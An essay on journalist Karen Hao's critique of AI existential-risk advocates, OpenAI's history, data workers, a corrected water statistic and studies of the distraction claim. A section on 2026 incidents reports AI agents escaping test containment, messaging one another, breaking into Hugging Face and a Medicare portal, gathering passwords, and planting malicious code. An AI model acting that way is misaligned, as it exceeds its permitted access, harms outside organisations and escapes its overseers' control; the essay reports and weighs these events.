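# Karen Hao on existential risk from AI, and her disagreements with AI safety advocates

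## What does Karen Hao say about the fear that AI could destroy humanity?

Karen Hao is a journalist who writes about the artificial intelligence industry and the people it affects. She recounts in Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025) that she spent three days in 2019 inside OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. MIT Technology Review published her profile of the company the following year, and OpenAI disliked it so much that it refused to speak to her for three years. She then covered China's technology industry from Hong Kong for The Wall Street Journal, and left to write a book about OpenAI while contributing to The Atlantic. The book, *Empire of AI*, was published in May 2025. Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, says it draws on 300 interviews with around 260 people, including 90 current or former OpenAI employees. Sam Altman,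 the company's chief executive, refused to talk to her.

*Empire of AI* is mostly about power: who builds AI, whose data and labour they use, and who gets a say. Hao treats the fear that AI could destroy humanity as something that needs explaining. She thinks people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to end the world share the same belief, and that this belief helps a handful of companies justify their control of the technology while the people harmed by AI go unheard. Many people who fear that AI could destroy humanity think she has misread them.

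Existential risk means the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. It has no agreed definition or test, but OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans in most economically valuable work". AI safety advocates are the researchers, writers and campaigners, inside and outside AI companies, who work to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation, has funded much of their work. The rationalists, a community around the website LessWrong and related blogs, developed many of the advocates' arguments.

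In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, an interview from late 2023, Hao contrasts OpenAI's use of "safety", which is mainly about extreme risks, with the ordinary sense in which a bridge is safe if it holds up under traffic. The AI safety field is also a social network with jobs and money in it. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (2023), by a researcher who began tracking AI safety with Princeton colleagues in spring 2022, describes how the field's members combine research with community-building and career advice, which they call "field-building".

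### From belief to control

Hao's interview with Democracy Now!, which she recorded in May 2025, contains her argument in its most complete form. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. AGI has no scientific grounding. No evidence shows that anyone can build it, so the conviction that it is coming soon is a matter of belief.
2. The believers fall into two factions. Boomers expect AGI to bring utopia, and doomers expect it to destroy humanity.
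3. Both factions think AGI is possible and near, and each concludes that it must control the technology itself.
4. Control by the believers rules out control by the public.
5. The costs of building AGI therefore fall on people who had no part in the decision.

Hao objects to AGI as a scientific idea because scientists still do not agree on what human intelligence is, even though the field's founders set out to recreate it in computers in the 1950s. Without an agreed definition, she argues, nobody can measure whether a machine has reached human intelligence, and there is no blueprint for what such a machine should look like or whom it should serve. OpenAI could therefore define AGI to suit itself. Hao told Big Think that people used to joke in the company's early days that every employee would define AGI differently.

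Hao concludes more from this than it shows. Her reporting is good evidence that a vague goal gives power to whoever gets to define it, but not that nobody can build a machine that does most human work. OpenAI's definition concerns economic output, so one can test a system against it task by task without a theory of intelligence, just as one can tell that a crane lifts more than a man without a theory of muscle. What AI systems can do is an empirical question, and the answer may change from year to year.

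Hao also tests believers by asking how their predictions would come about. One boomer told her that after AGI "everything becomes perfect". She asked how AGI would feed people who have no food now. He was not sure, but thought it might help the middle class, perhaps through cash payouts. She asked who would pay them and through what institution, and came away thinking the logic did not hold.

In Hao's account, the doomers start from the premise that human intelligence is entirely computational, so enough data and computing power will eventually reproduce it. People learn from one another through communication that is slow and full of misunderstanding, but the doomers believe digital minds could communicate perfectly and so improve much faster. These minds would become something like a superior species, and they argue that no inferior species has ever ruled a superior one. Hao objects that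 this leaves out the physical world. She asks whether these beings have bodies, who builds the bodies, and how the machines get control of anything.

Those are reasonable questions, but AI safety advocates have other reasons for the same fear. One is a question in the notes to *The threat that AI poses to human life*, an episode of the Australian radio show The Minefield on which Hao was the guest: if people make something more capable than themselves, what assurance do they have that it would keep putting their interests before its own goals? This argument doesn't depend on any premise about perfect communication or the rise of species. Hao's question about the physical world still applies to it, though her account of what doomers think about the brain mostly doesn't.

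Hao is milder in a public lecture from the same year, UNSW's *Karen Hao* (2025), where she calls the predictions of utopia and doom "extreme extrapolations of what actually exists in the scientific literature" and adds that nothing in that literature settles the matter either way. This is easier to defend than the charge that the predictions are pure belief, because an extrapolation starts from real findings and the dispute is over how far they stretch. She also says that the doomers are "genuinely concerned", and that the responsibility weighs on some of them so heavily that they begin to crack.

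Hao explains the belief that AI could destroy humanity partly in sociological terms. She told Democracy Now! that AI researchers are mostly men, that almost none are Black, and that they largely come from backgrounds that leave them free to think about theoretical futures while other people must worry about their next pay cheque. That may well explain who worries about what, but it has no bearing on whether the fear is correct.

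Hao's argument depends mostly on the step from belief to control, which is also the step most open to dispute. Somebody who thinks AGI is near and dangerous might want to build it first, but might equally want a government to run it, or want nobody to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent doomers, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is hard to read as an attempt to control AGI. Hao's inference therefore fails logically, but it works better as a description of the people at the centre of her reporting, many of whom worked at companies that were trying to build AGI.

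Hao compares these companies to empires to explain how they justify their work. In the UNSW lecture she draws four parallels. Empires claim resources that are not theirs, exploit labour, and monopolise the production of knowledge. To illustrate the third, she asks her audience to imagine a climate science in which fossil fuel companies pay most of the scientists. Fourth, empires present themselves as the good empire, which must be strong enough to beat an evil one. The fear that AI could destroy humanity supports this last claim. She told Hendrix that each AI company claims that it alone has the scientific and moral clarity to bring people to heaven, and that otherwise everyone may go to hell. In this account, the evil empire is now China, and in OpenAI's early days it was Google.

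AI's harms fall on people far from this debate, such as the Kenyan data workers and Chilean water activists Hao interviewed. She had planned a book about separate harms along AI's supply chain, but by the end of her reporting she thought they had something in common, because every community she spoke to described losing the power to determine its own future. She says democracy cannot survive if most of the world comes to feel that way. In language like the doomers', she told Hendrix that the escalating size and resource consumption of AI systems is "the thing that is bringing us towards catastrophe".

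### OpenAI's factions

Hao tells the history of OpenAI as a series of clashes over who should control a technology that nobody could define. Altman and Elon Musk co-founded it as a nonprofit in 2015. In the Big Think interview, she traces the founding fear to Musk, who worried that Google was hiring all the best researchers and that the profit motive would corrupt a powerful technology, as it already seemed to be doing to social media. Her account of Altman's part was less flattering by 2025, when she told Democracy Now! that he could not match Google's money or head start, so he looked for a mission that would attract talent and goodwill. She points to a 2013 blog post in which Altman reflected that the most successful founders set out to create a religion and find that a company is the easiest way to do it. Both accounts may be true, since Musk could have been afraid while Altman was thinking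 about recruitment and goodwill. However, a blog post written two years earlier is weak evidence of what anyone intended in 2015.

The nonprofit soon ran short of money. Ilya Sutskever, who became its chief scientist, believed researchers already had the techniques for advanced AI and needed only to scale them up with more data and chips, which was very expensive. Musk tried to take over the organisation, failed, and left in early 2018, withdrawing the funding he had promised. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit to raise investment.

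The next break came in 2020 over GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted to release it to businesses, let people get used to the technology, and earn money for further research. Dario Amodei, a senior scientist, and his sister Daniela wanted more testing and adjustment first. Dario left with a large part of the team and founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's biggest competitors. The episode suits Hao's argument especially well because people who feared careless development responded by starting another company to develop the same technology.

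Each side then took ChatGPT as proof that it was right. Within about a year, the product had some 100 million users. The optimists thought the inventive uses people found for it showed that early release worked. The other camp saw people abusing it and wondered how anyone could foresee its dangers when the company had completely failed to foresee its popularity.

OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023 (CJR, *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry*, 2023). A few days later, Hao told Hendrix in *The Saga at OpenAI* (2023) that she had "absolutely no idea" why. She found an answer while reporting for her book. The board leaned towards the doomers and had taken Altman for one of them, then began to doubt it. (Both boomers and doomers told Hao that Altman was one of their own.) The directors had also caught him in inconsistencies, including over entities that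 they thought OpenAI owned but that belonged to him. In the UNSW lecture, Hao explains that because the directors thought AI might transform civilisation for good or ill, they saw an unreliable leader as potentially catastrophic.

Altman was back in five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and by Hao's account money was a large part of the reason. Staff were waiting on a share sale that depended on Altman, and some had already committed the proceeds to buying a house. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, relied on him for access to the technology.

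Hao concludes from the episode that self-regulation does not work, and that a tiny group was deciding a matter that concerned everyone. That seems right, but the episode does not fit well with the idea that fear of catastrophe supports corporate power. For that week at least, the fear and the commercial interest were opposed. The doomers held the formal authority, used it against the chief executive, and lost to people with a financial stake in the company.

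### What she wants instead

Hao objects to what she calls the "scale-at-all-costs" approach, the pursuit of an "everything machine" with ever more data and computing power, rather than to AI in general. She prefers small systems that each do one task and learn from carefully chosen data. Her best-known example is AlphaFold, a system from Google's AI lab DeepMind that predicts how proteins fold, which helps with drug discovery. DeepMind trained it on amino acid sequences and protein structures rather than the whole internet, and the work won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. She also praises systems that help radiologists find cancer early in medical scans.

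Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori radio station in New Zealand, is a smaller example of the politics she has in mind. The station wanted to transcribe archive recordings for people learning the Māori language, but had too few fluent speakers to do it by hand. It first asked people in its community whether they wanted an AI tool at all. After they agreed, the station explained what the data was for and how it would protect it, then asked for donations of speech. In a few days, people gave a couple of hundred hours of audio, enough to train a working speech recognition model.

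AlphaFold is a more complicated example than Hao makes it. DeepMind was already giving AGI as its reason for existing, as Hao herself told Hendrix, though it did not yet treat AGI as a race. Her model of good AI came from a lab with an AGI mission, which suggests that she objects more to the race and the scale than to the belief. She also cites DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose makers put its training cost at around $6 million, as proof that Silicon Valley's spending was never the only path to capable AI. But DeepSeek is a general-purpose language model, so it shows that companies can build everything machines cheaply, which would not reassure people who fear such machines.

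Hao approaches control of AI through what the companies need from other people: data, labour, land, energy, water, and places to deploy their products, such as schools and hospitals. She argues that people can refuse to provide each of these or bargain over them. She likes local decisions, such as those made by school boards, because they are faster and suit the setting. She also insists that democratic control must include the power to stop a release. She told Big Think that Meta is not being democratic when it lets anyone download its models, because nobody outside Meta had a say in whether to release them. AI safety advocates who want to slow the technology down could agree with much of this, and nobody considers a protein-folding program a rogue superintelligence.

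Hao's argument depends on her claim that AI's present course is not inevitable. In *The chilling truth about the AI industry*, Baggs and Goodall contrast her view with that of Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, who thinks people have no choice but to let AI into their lives.

### How her account changed

In 2023 Hao spoke of a "techno-optimist camp" and an "existential-risk camp", and already called both quasi-religious in their extreme forms. Later she usually called them "boomers" and "doomers". She did not coin this pair of terms. The Economist's article *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) included the line "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance" two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman.

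She was also more inclined then to leave the sharpest criticism to others. Her October 2023 Atlantic article, "The New AI Panic", was about American proposals to restrict exports of powerful AI models to China. *U.S. Weighs Limiting AI Exports to China, Risking Conflict and Slowing Innovation*, Sumability's summary of the article, attributes to "some experts" the point that worry about such models distracts from present harms. A month later she made a related complaint herself. She told Hendrix that she firmly supported some ideas in President Biden's executive order on AI, such as testing systems for discrimination before using them in sensitive settings, but that policies driven by existential risk had been "stapled on". She took this as a sign of how heavily policymakers relied on the companies for advice.

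Hao's proposed solution changed more than her view of the problem. In late 2023 she wanted elected governments to regulate the companies, and urged people to tell their representatives what they wanted. By May 2025 she had given up on federal regulation for the time being. She told Hendrix that it was "not the answer" and that pressure would have to come from below until there was "leadership at the top again".

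Hao also developed her comparison with empires. She first applied it to the AI industry as a whole, but in the book she treats each company as an empire competing with the others. She was still making the comparison in January 2026, in an interview with The Intercept (2026). That spring, Musk and Altman fought over OpenAI's origins in a California court. In Prophecy Update's *Karen Hao* (2026), a repost of an interview from just after the trial, she says it was good to see much of what she had discovered "being laid out". Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, a Fourth of July broadcast that ran again in 2026, contains no newer material because it is a cut of the May 2025 interview. The Singju Post (2025) had already transcribed the same cut.

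### The claims at issue

Some of the most quotable criticism in these conversations comes from Hao's interviewers. Amy Goodman of Democracy Now! called OpenAI's mission "a gimmick". Hendrix wrote in the introduction to his 2023 interview that talk of a dangerous breakthrough amounted to "a marketing boost" for the company. The suggestion that extinction is "a kind of decoy" appears as a question in the notes to the Minefield episode, which ABC's *AI and the Cost to Human Life* (2025) dates to 7 September 2025. The notes contain no answer from Hao.

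Hao's statements contain three claims that can be tested against evidence. One is that AI is already harming people, as her reporting from several countries is meant to show, while the prediction of extinction is a speculative extrapolation that its believers cannot explain step by step.

Hao also argues that focusing on existential risk distracts from present harms by reducing the attention, money or law-making devoted to them. Her main example is Altman's testimony to the Senate during the Biden administration. She told Democracy Now! that senators asked about jobs, copyright and the environment, but Altman redirected them to rogue AI systems that did not yet exist, after which "all the senators shifted" to future regulation. In that account, she paraphrases Altman's words.

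The company-interest claim is that warnings of catastrophe benefit AI companies, whether or not the speakers are sincere. In Hao's version, if only people who understand a terrifying technology may govern it, and the companies let nobody else examine their models, regulators will end up asking the companies what to do. Her own account complicates this claim, because when Altman returned to the Senate in 2025, he asked for light regulation and warned about losing to China rather than catastrophe. Others in the industry have continued to warn of catastrophe, most visibly in the September 2026 episode that Fortune (2026) covered.

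## Are the present harms documented and the catastrophic risks speculative?

Hao ranks AI's dangers by the evidence for them. She puts exploited workers and strained communities first because she has met the people concerned, and extinction last because nobody has managed to explain to her how it would happen. This ranking makes sense as long as the present harms are documented and the catastrophic risks are speculative. Her reporting on workers holds up well, but her most striking figure about water was wrong by a factor of a thousand. In 2026, AI companies also disclosed that their systems had broken into computers nobody intended them to access.

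### Data workers

Companies that build chatbots hire people to label the examples the systems learn from, including violent and sexual text that a chatbot should learn not to produce. Hao told Democracy Now! that she had spoken to Kenyan workers on contract to OpenAI who decided to form a union and take their story to the international press. In January 2023, Time magazine found from payslips and internal documents that workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI was paying their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama responded that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that its fee had to cover all its other costs. Hao also wrote for MIT Technology Review in 2022 about Venezuelans who took up similar work when their country's economy collapsed.

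The two sides differ by a dollar or two an hour on pay, but they largely agree about what the work was. The objection that other jobs in Nairobi pay no better answers a complaint about wages, but it doesn't help someone whose job is to read descriptions of child abuse all day.

Some of Hao's other examples are harder to assess. She told Democracy Now! that around 35 unlicensed gas turbines were powering Elon Musk's Colossus supercomputer in Memphis and polluting a community that had long lacked clean air. She also said that children had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. It is much easier to count turbines than to show that a chatbot caused a death. In the same interview, she described Meta surprising people in New Mexico with a data centre that "drinks all of your freshwater", but there were problems with her evidence about water.

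### The water in Cerrillos

Andy Masley (2025), who headed an effective altruism group in Washington, checked each claim about water in Hao's book. The worst error he found concerns a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago, Chile. Local activists had found in Google's environmental filing that the centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that this could be more than a thousand times what the residents used.

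A flow of 169 litres a second is 5,329,584,000 litres a year. Hao had a document that gave residential water use in Cerrillos in 2019 as 5,097,946, which she took to be litres. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1,045. But if 88,000 residents used 5,097,946 litres in a year, each used about 0.16 litres a day for all household purposes, less than a tenth of what an adult needs to drink to stay alive. If the figure is in cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each, each resident used 159 litres a day, close to the 180 that Masley cites as the Chilean average.

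| | If the figure is in litres | If the figure is in cubic metres |
|---|---|---|
| Cerrillos residents, 2019 | 5,097,946 litres | 5,097,946,000 litres |
| Per resident per day | about 0.16 litres | about 159 litres |
| Data centre's maximum, relative to residents | 1,045 times | 1.045 times |

Masley also found a local demand study in which Cerrillos, neighbouring Maipú and part of a third municipality together used 54,148,639 cubic metres in 2019. Cerrillos accounts for about a tenth of that, which nearly matches Hao's number.

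The Chilean figure can also be checked against one a few pages later in Hao's book, where she reports that a Google data centre planned for Uruguay would have used two million gallons of water a day, as much as 55,000 people. A reader commenting on the exchange between Hao and Masley found it suspicious that one data centre would use as much water as a town and another as much as a thousand towns. At the water use per person implied by the Uruguayan figures, the Chilean centre's maximum would supply about 106,000 people, a little more than the population of Cerrillos.

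With the units corrected, the data centre at its permitted maximum would use about as much water as all the residents of Cerrillos. Masley thinks it would have used far less, because companies ask for permits that cover the hottest weather with every server running. A Google site in Oregon with the same permitted maximum used about a fifth of it. He therefore expects that the Cerrillos site would have used about a million gallons a day, which he calculates is 3% of the regional system's demand, or as much water as 19,500 people use. That is 0.22 times the population of Cerrillos, so he puts the error at a factor of 4,500 rather than 1,000.

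His conversion from gallons to litres is slightly off. Dividing a million gallons a day by the residents' actual use gives about 0.27, and the difference from his figure hardly matters. The factor of a thousand is a plain mistake, but the remaining factor of four or five is an estimate that relies on a single data centre in Oregon.

Hao had been suspicious of the number herself. She replied under Masley's post that it came from a freedom of information request to the water authority, and that her collaborator, a Chilean journalist, had asked the authority whether it had confused litres with cubic metres. The authority never answered. The two of them then consulted Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the story, who corroborated the figure, and Hao printed it. So she did check, but by asking people about a number that she could have tested by dividing it by the population.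 Masley answered that the table she had sent him gave no units at all. (Hao later said that the document gave them as "litros de agua".)

On 17 December 2025 Hao (2025) published a correction on her website, took full responsibility for the error and thanked Masley. Her revised sentence says that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She kept the permitted maximum because there is no agreed estimate of how far below it an unbuilt data centre's use will fall, and because companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it sought a 48% increase for three data centres in Aragon, Spain. The first is a good reason to give the maximum. The Amazon case shows that limits can rise, but not that data centres use all the water they are permitted. The revised sentence is true, though many readers will take "could" to mean "would".

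### Withdrawn and consumed

Masley also objected to Hao's claim that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year worldwide by 2027. Hao cited researchers at the University of California, Riverside, but their figure was for withdrawal, which is all the water that people take from a river, lake or other source. Consumption is the part that does not go back, usually because it evaporates.

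The distinction matters here because most of the water in the forecast passes through the power stations that supply the data centres and then returns to its source. The Riverside researchers expected AI to withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion, so about nine-tenths would go back. Masley estimates that only about 3% of the total would be drinking water. Hao emphasises "potable—yes, potable—water" just before giving the figure, so a reader would naturally assume that all of it was drinking water.

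Hao had attributed most of Masley's criticisms to philosophical differences, but she changed this passage as well. She replaced "consume" with "use", described the water as mostly fresh, and explained that some of it is used to generate electricity. Masley added a note to the top of his post commending her. He wrote that she had been "super direct" and had corrected the two major problems he found, although he still disagreed with some of her presentation.

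Later estimates support Masley on the size of the problem and Hao on how little companies disclose about it. In *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, De Vries-Gao (2025) estimates AI's water footprint in 2025 at between 312.5 and 764.6 billion litres, much closer to the Riverside figure for consumption than to the one for withdrawal. He had to approximate from the general performance of data centres, and found that technology companies often disclose too little to establish even that. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes work by two Harvard researchers who treat cooling and electricity as separate water problems, because a town can have one without the other.

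Masley concedes in *The AI water issue is fake* that data centres can cause problems with water and need careful planning. A writer who respects Hao says in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* that the industry deserves criticism for some things it has done, but not for wasting water.

The correction barely weakens Hao's complaint about who gets to decide. Uruguay's environment ministry refused to reveal how much water Google planned to use, on the ground that the number was proprietary. Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher, had to sue for it, and won in March 2023. Google later switched to a waterless cooling system and said it would cut the facility to a third of its size. Masley estimates that the original plan would have taken about 0.3% of the municipal supply, or 1.5% if the centre had used its full two million gallons a day. He may well be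 right that nobody would have gone thirsty, but the government still refused to tell people living through a drought how much of their drinking water Google wanted.

This dispute has no bearing on extinction risk, but it does show that a documented claim can still be wrong. The Cerrillos figure was physically impossible, even though it had an official document and an endnote behind it and had got past four fact-checkers.

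### A goal without a definition

Hao calls extinction speculative largely because she thinks AGI has no scientific grounding. Her argument is that nobody agrees on what would count as AGI, not that AI will stop improving before it becomes dangerous. In the Democracy Now! interview, she never predicts that progress will stall, and she calls for rules to stop companies from developing technology that automates people's jobs, which suggests she thinks they might succeed.

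In May 2025, Hao said that people were already losing their jobs to AI, less because it could really replace them than because executives thought it was capable enough. Her doubts about AI's abilities concerned the systems of the day, and such judgements quickly become outdated. In tests that Anthropic ran before releasing models in 2026, a single model might work on a hacking exercise for 10 to 34 hours. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, found and combined previously unknown security flaws. Developers didn't need to settle what AGI is to build these systems, so the lack of a definition is a poor guide to how dangerous AI is.

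### The incidents of 2026

According to Hao, Sam Altman steered the Senate towards rogue AI systems that did not yet exist. His company, OpenAI, has since reported something close to one. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened that July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and meant to keep them off the internet. Some of the exercises may have had no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave one another messages, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. Most of them already had an answer that OpenAI's marking would have accepted, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

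One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and the intrusion grew over the following days. Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. AI safety advocates have predicted this sort of behaviour for years. They reason that access and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to acquire them.

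In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on messages tabled in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

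OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told the agency responsible on 10 September by emailing an address for public tip-offs, and staff found the email the next day. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's disclosure later that month and the prime minister's criticism of OpenAI's response.

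In September, Anthropic published its own assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The instructions for these exercises stated that the models had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to the public repository that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used a password from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote throughout the incident that its surroundings were simulated.

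Anthropic at first largely accepted the models' accounts, and in July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers then re-ran the Mythos 5 episode from various points with stronger hints that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a system's makers intend. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

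Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products. However, OpenAI had outside security advisers validate its findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The evidence in the Medicare case also includes a government's correspondence.

### Reckless companies or dangerous systems

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the Hugging Face episode on negligence. In his account, OpenAI took an ordinary kind of agent that millions of programmers use with few problems, added dangerous features, removed the restrictions and ran many of them with poor containment. It wanted a good score on a test that it considered a milestone toward superintelligence. Newport compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving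 cars on a motorway and hoping that one of them wins a navigation contest before it crashes. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and thinks all of it is avoidable.

Hao could agree with nearly all of that. Newport also thinks that people who believe they are deciding humanity's fate stop caring about the damage they do along the way. He has come to think this belief explains more of the companies' irresponsible behaviour than money does.

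The record supports him on negligence. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards, and one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, more than a month before the break-in. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this behavior meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with this failure. Anthropic likewise believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

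But poor containment explains only how the agents got out, not why Claude Opus 4.7, in one of Anthropic's four cases, attacked a target it had correctly identified as a real company. The pursuit of a hacking score also doesn't explain the Medicare breach, because that agent was doing desk research. A company can be reckless with a system that is also dangerous, but Newport writes as if only one could be true.

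Unlike Hao, Newport also predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence. He says that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough and that many key innovations are still missing. The incidents aren't evidence for this, and he gives little argument for it in the piece. One reader replied that between early 2026 and September, the best models went from scoring about 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, to solving it. A single test can't settle what is possible, but Newport would need a stronger argument to justify his certainty.

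He is more convincing when he denies that the incidents show a path to extinction. But the incidents partly answer Hao's question about how machines without bodies would get control of anything, since these agents did it over a network with other people's passwords. They also confirm one premise of the catastrophic argument, that capable systems will sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for.

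The rest of the argument is still a forecast. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did work together, but the effort grew out of trying to pass a test, and the company began shutting down the runs once its staff understood what was happening. To threaten humanity, a system would have to keep going after people tried to stop it and gain control of things that can kill enormous numbers of people. No agent in these incidents came close to doing either, although the incident in Australia went unreported inside OpenAI for almost two months.

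## Does attention to extinction take attention away from present harms?

Attention can mean what the public worries about, what the press covers, what funders pay for, or what lawmakers write rules about, and any of these can change without the others. Hao's distraction claim depends mostly on the attention of lawmakers, since her main example is a Senate hearing. It doesn't require the public to have stopped caring about data workers or water.

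She also makes a claim about power that none of these measures can test. She told Hendrix that the companies and "the people at the top" now decide whose data they can take, who has privacy and who gets economic opportunities. The same few companies could keep making those decisions even if newspapers wrote about data workers every day and Congress held monthly hearings on them.

### Whittaker's version

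Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made a sharper version of the distraction claim two years before Hao's book came out. She had organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for American military drones, and says the company forced her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. In a May 2023 Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she responded to Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google to warn that AI might destroy humanity. She said such warnings distract people from the fact that "a handful of corporations" control the technology and will decide what it does and whom it serves.

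Part of Hao's complaint was about whose warnings get heard. Google had fired the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people, and Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. This is a better example than most because a famous scientist publicly ranked present harms below existential risk, but it doesn't show that anybody acted on the ranking.

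Whittaker gave Slate a moral version of the argument, which Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She thinks the focus on extinction implies that a risk is only big enough to matter once it threatens the most privileged people. That is a fair criticism of anyone who would leave present harms alone until then. But people can fear extinction and still want to address present harms now, and extinction would kill low-paid workers too.

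Others have since made milder and stronger versions of this claim. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but criticises the "outsized attention" given to AGI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons.

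### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in subject.

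Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood of those harms within ten years, or the impact they would have. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim is right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change. The researchers adjusted the p-values for the many hypotheses they were testing.

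| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01), first | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37), second | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051), second | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only one of the six changes is a fall, but it is the largest change, and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. People in the second experiment who had read about extinction may therefore have thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The third experiment found no such effect. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. However, participants in the second experiment rated one statement about immediate harms, while those in the third rated several.

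A rating scale also lets people report more concern about every harm at once. Distraction is a problem when something is scarce, such as a senator's time or a foundation's budget, and someone who rates both kinds of harm eight out of ten hasn't had to choose between them. The earlier experiments included rankings and a petition, which come closer to a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

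The bigger limit is that the experiments tested only brief exposure. Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, while years of lobbying and coverage can change which experts officials call, which specialists get jobs and which bills staff draft. Even the participants who read no headlines during the experiments had lived through 2023, when warnings of extinction were all over the news. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already seen many, with no comparison group from a country where the debate never happened.

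In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a rationalist reply on LessWrong, goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, better interprets the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual people, but not as evidence about what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

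Warnings of extinction may also just attract less public attention than other concerns about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that these warnings have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Press coverage

Extinction gets a fairly small share of the news about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles on AI's negative effects, published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal ones such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.2%.

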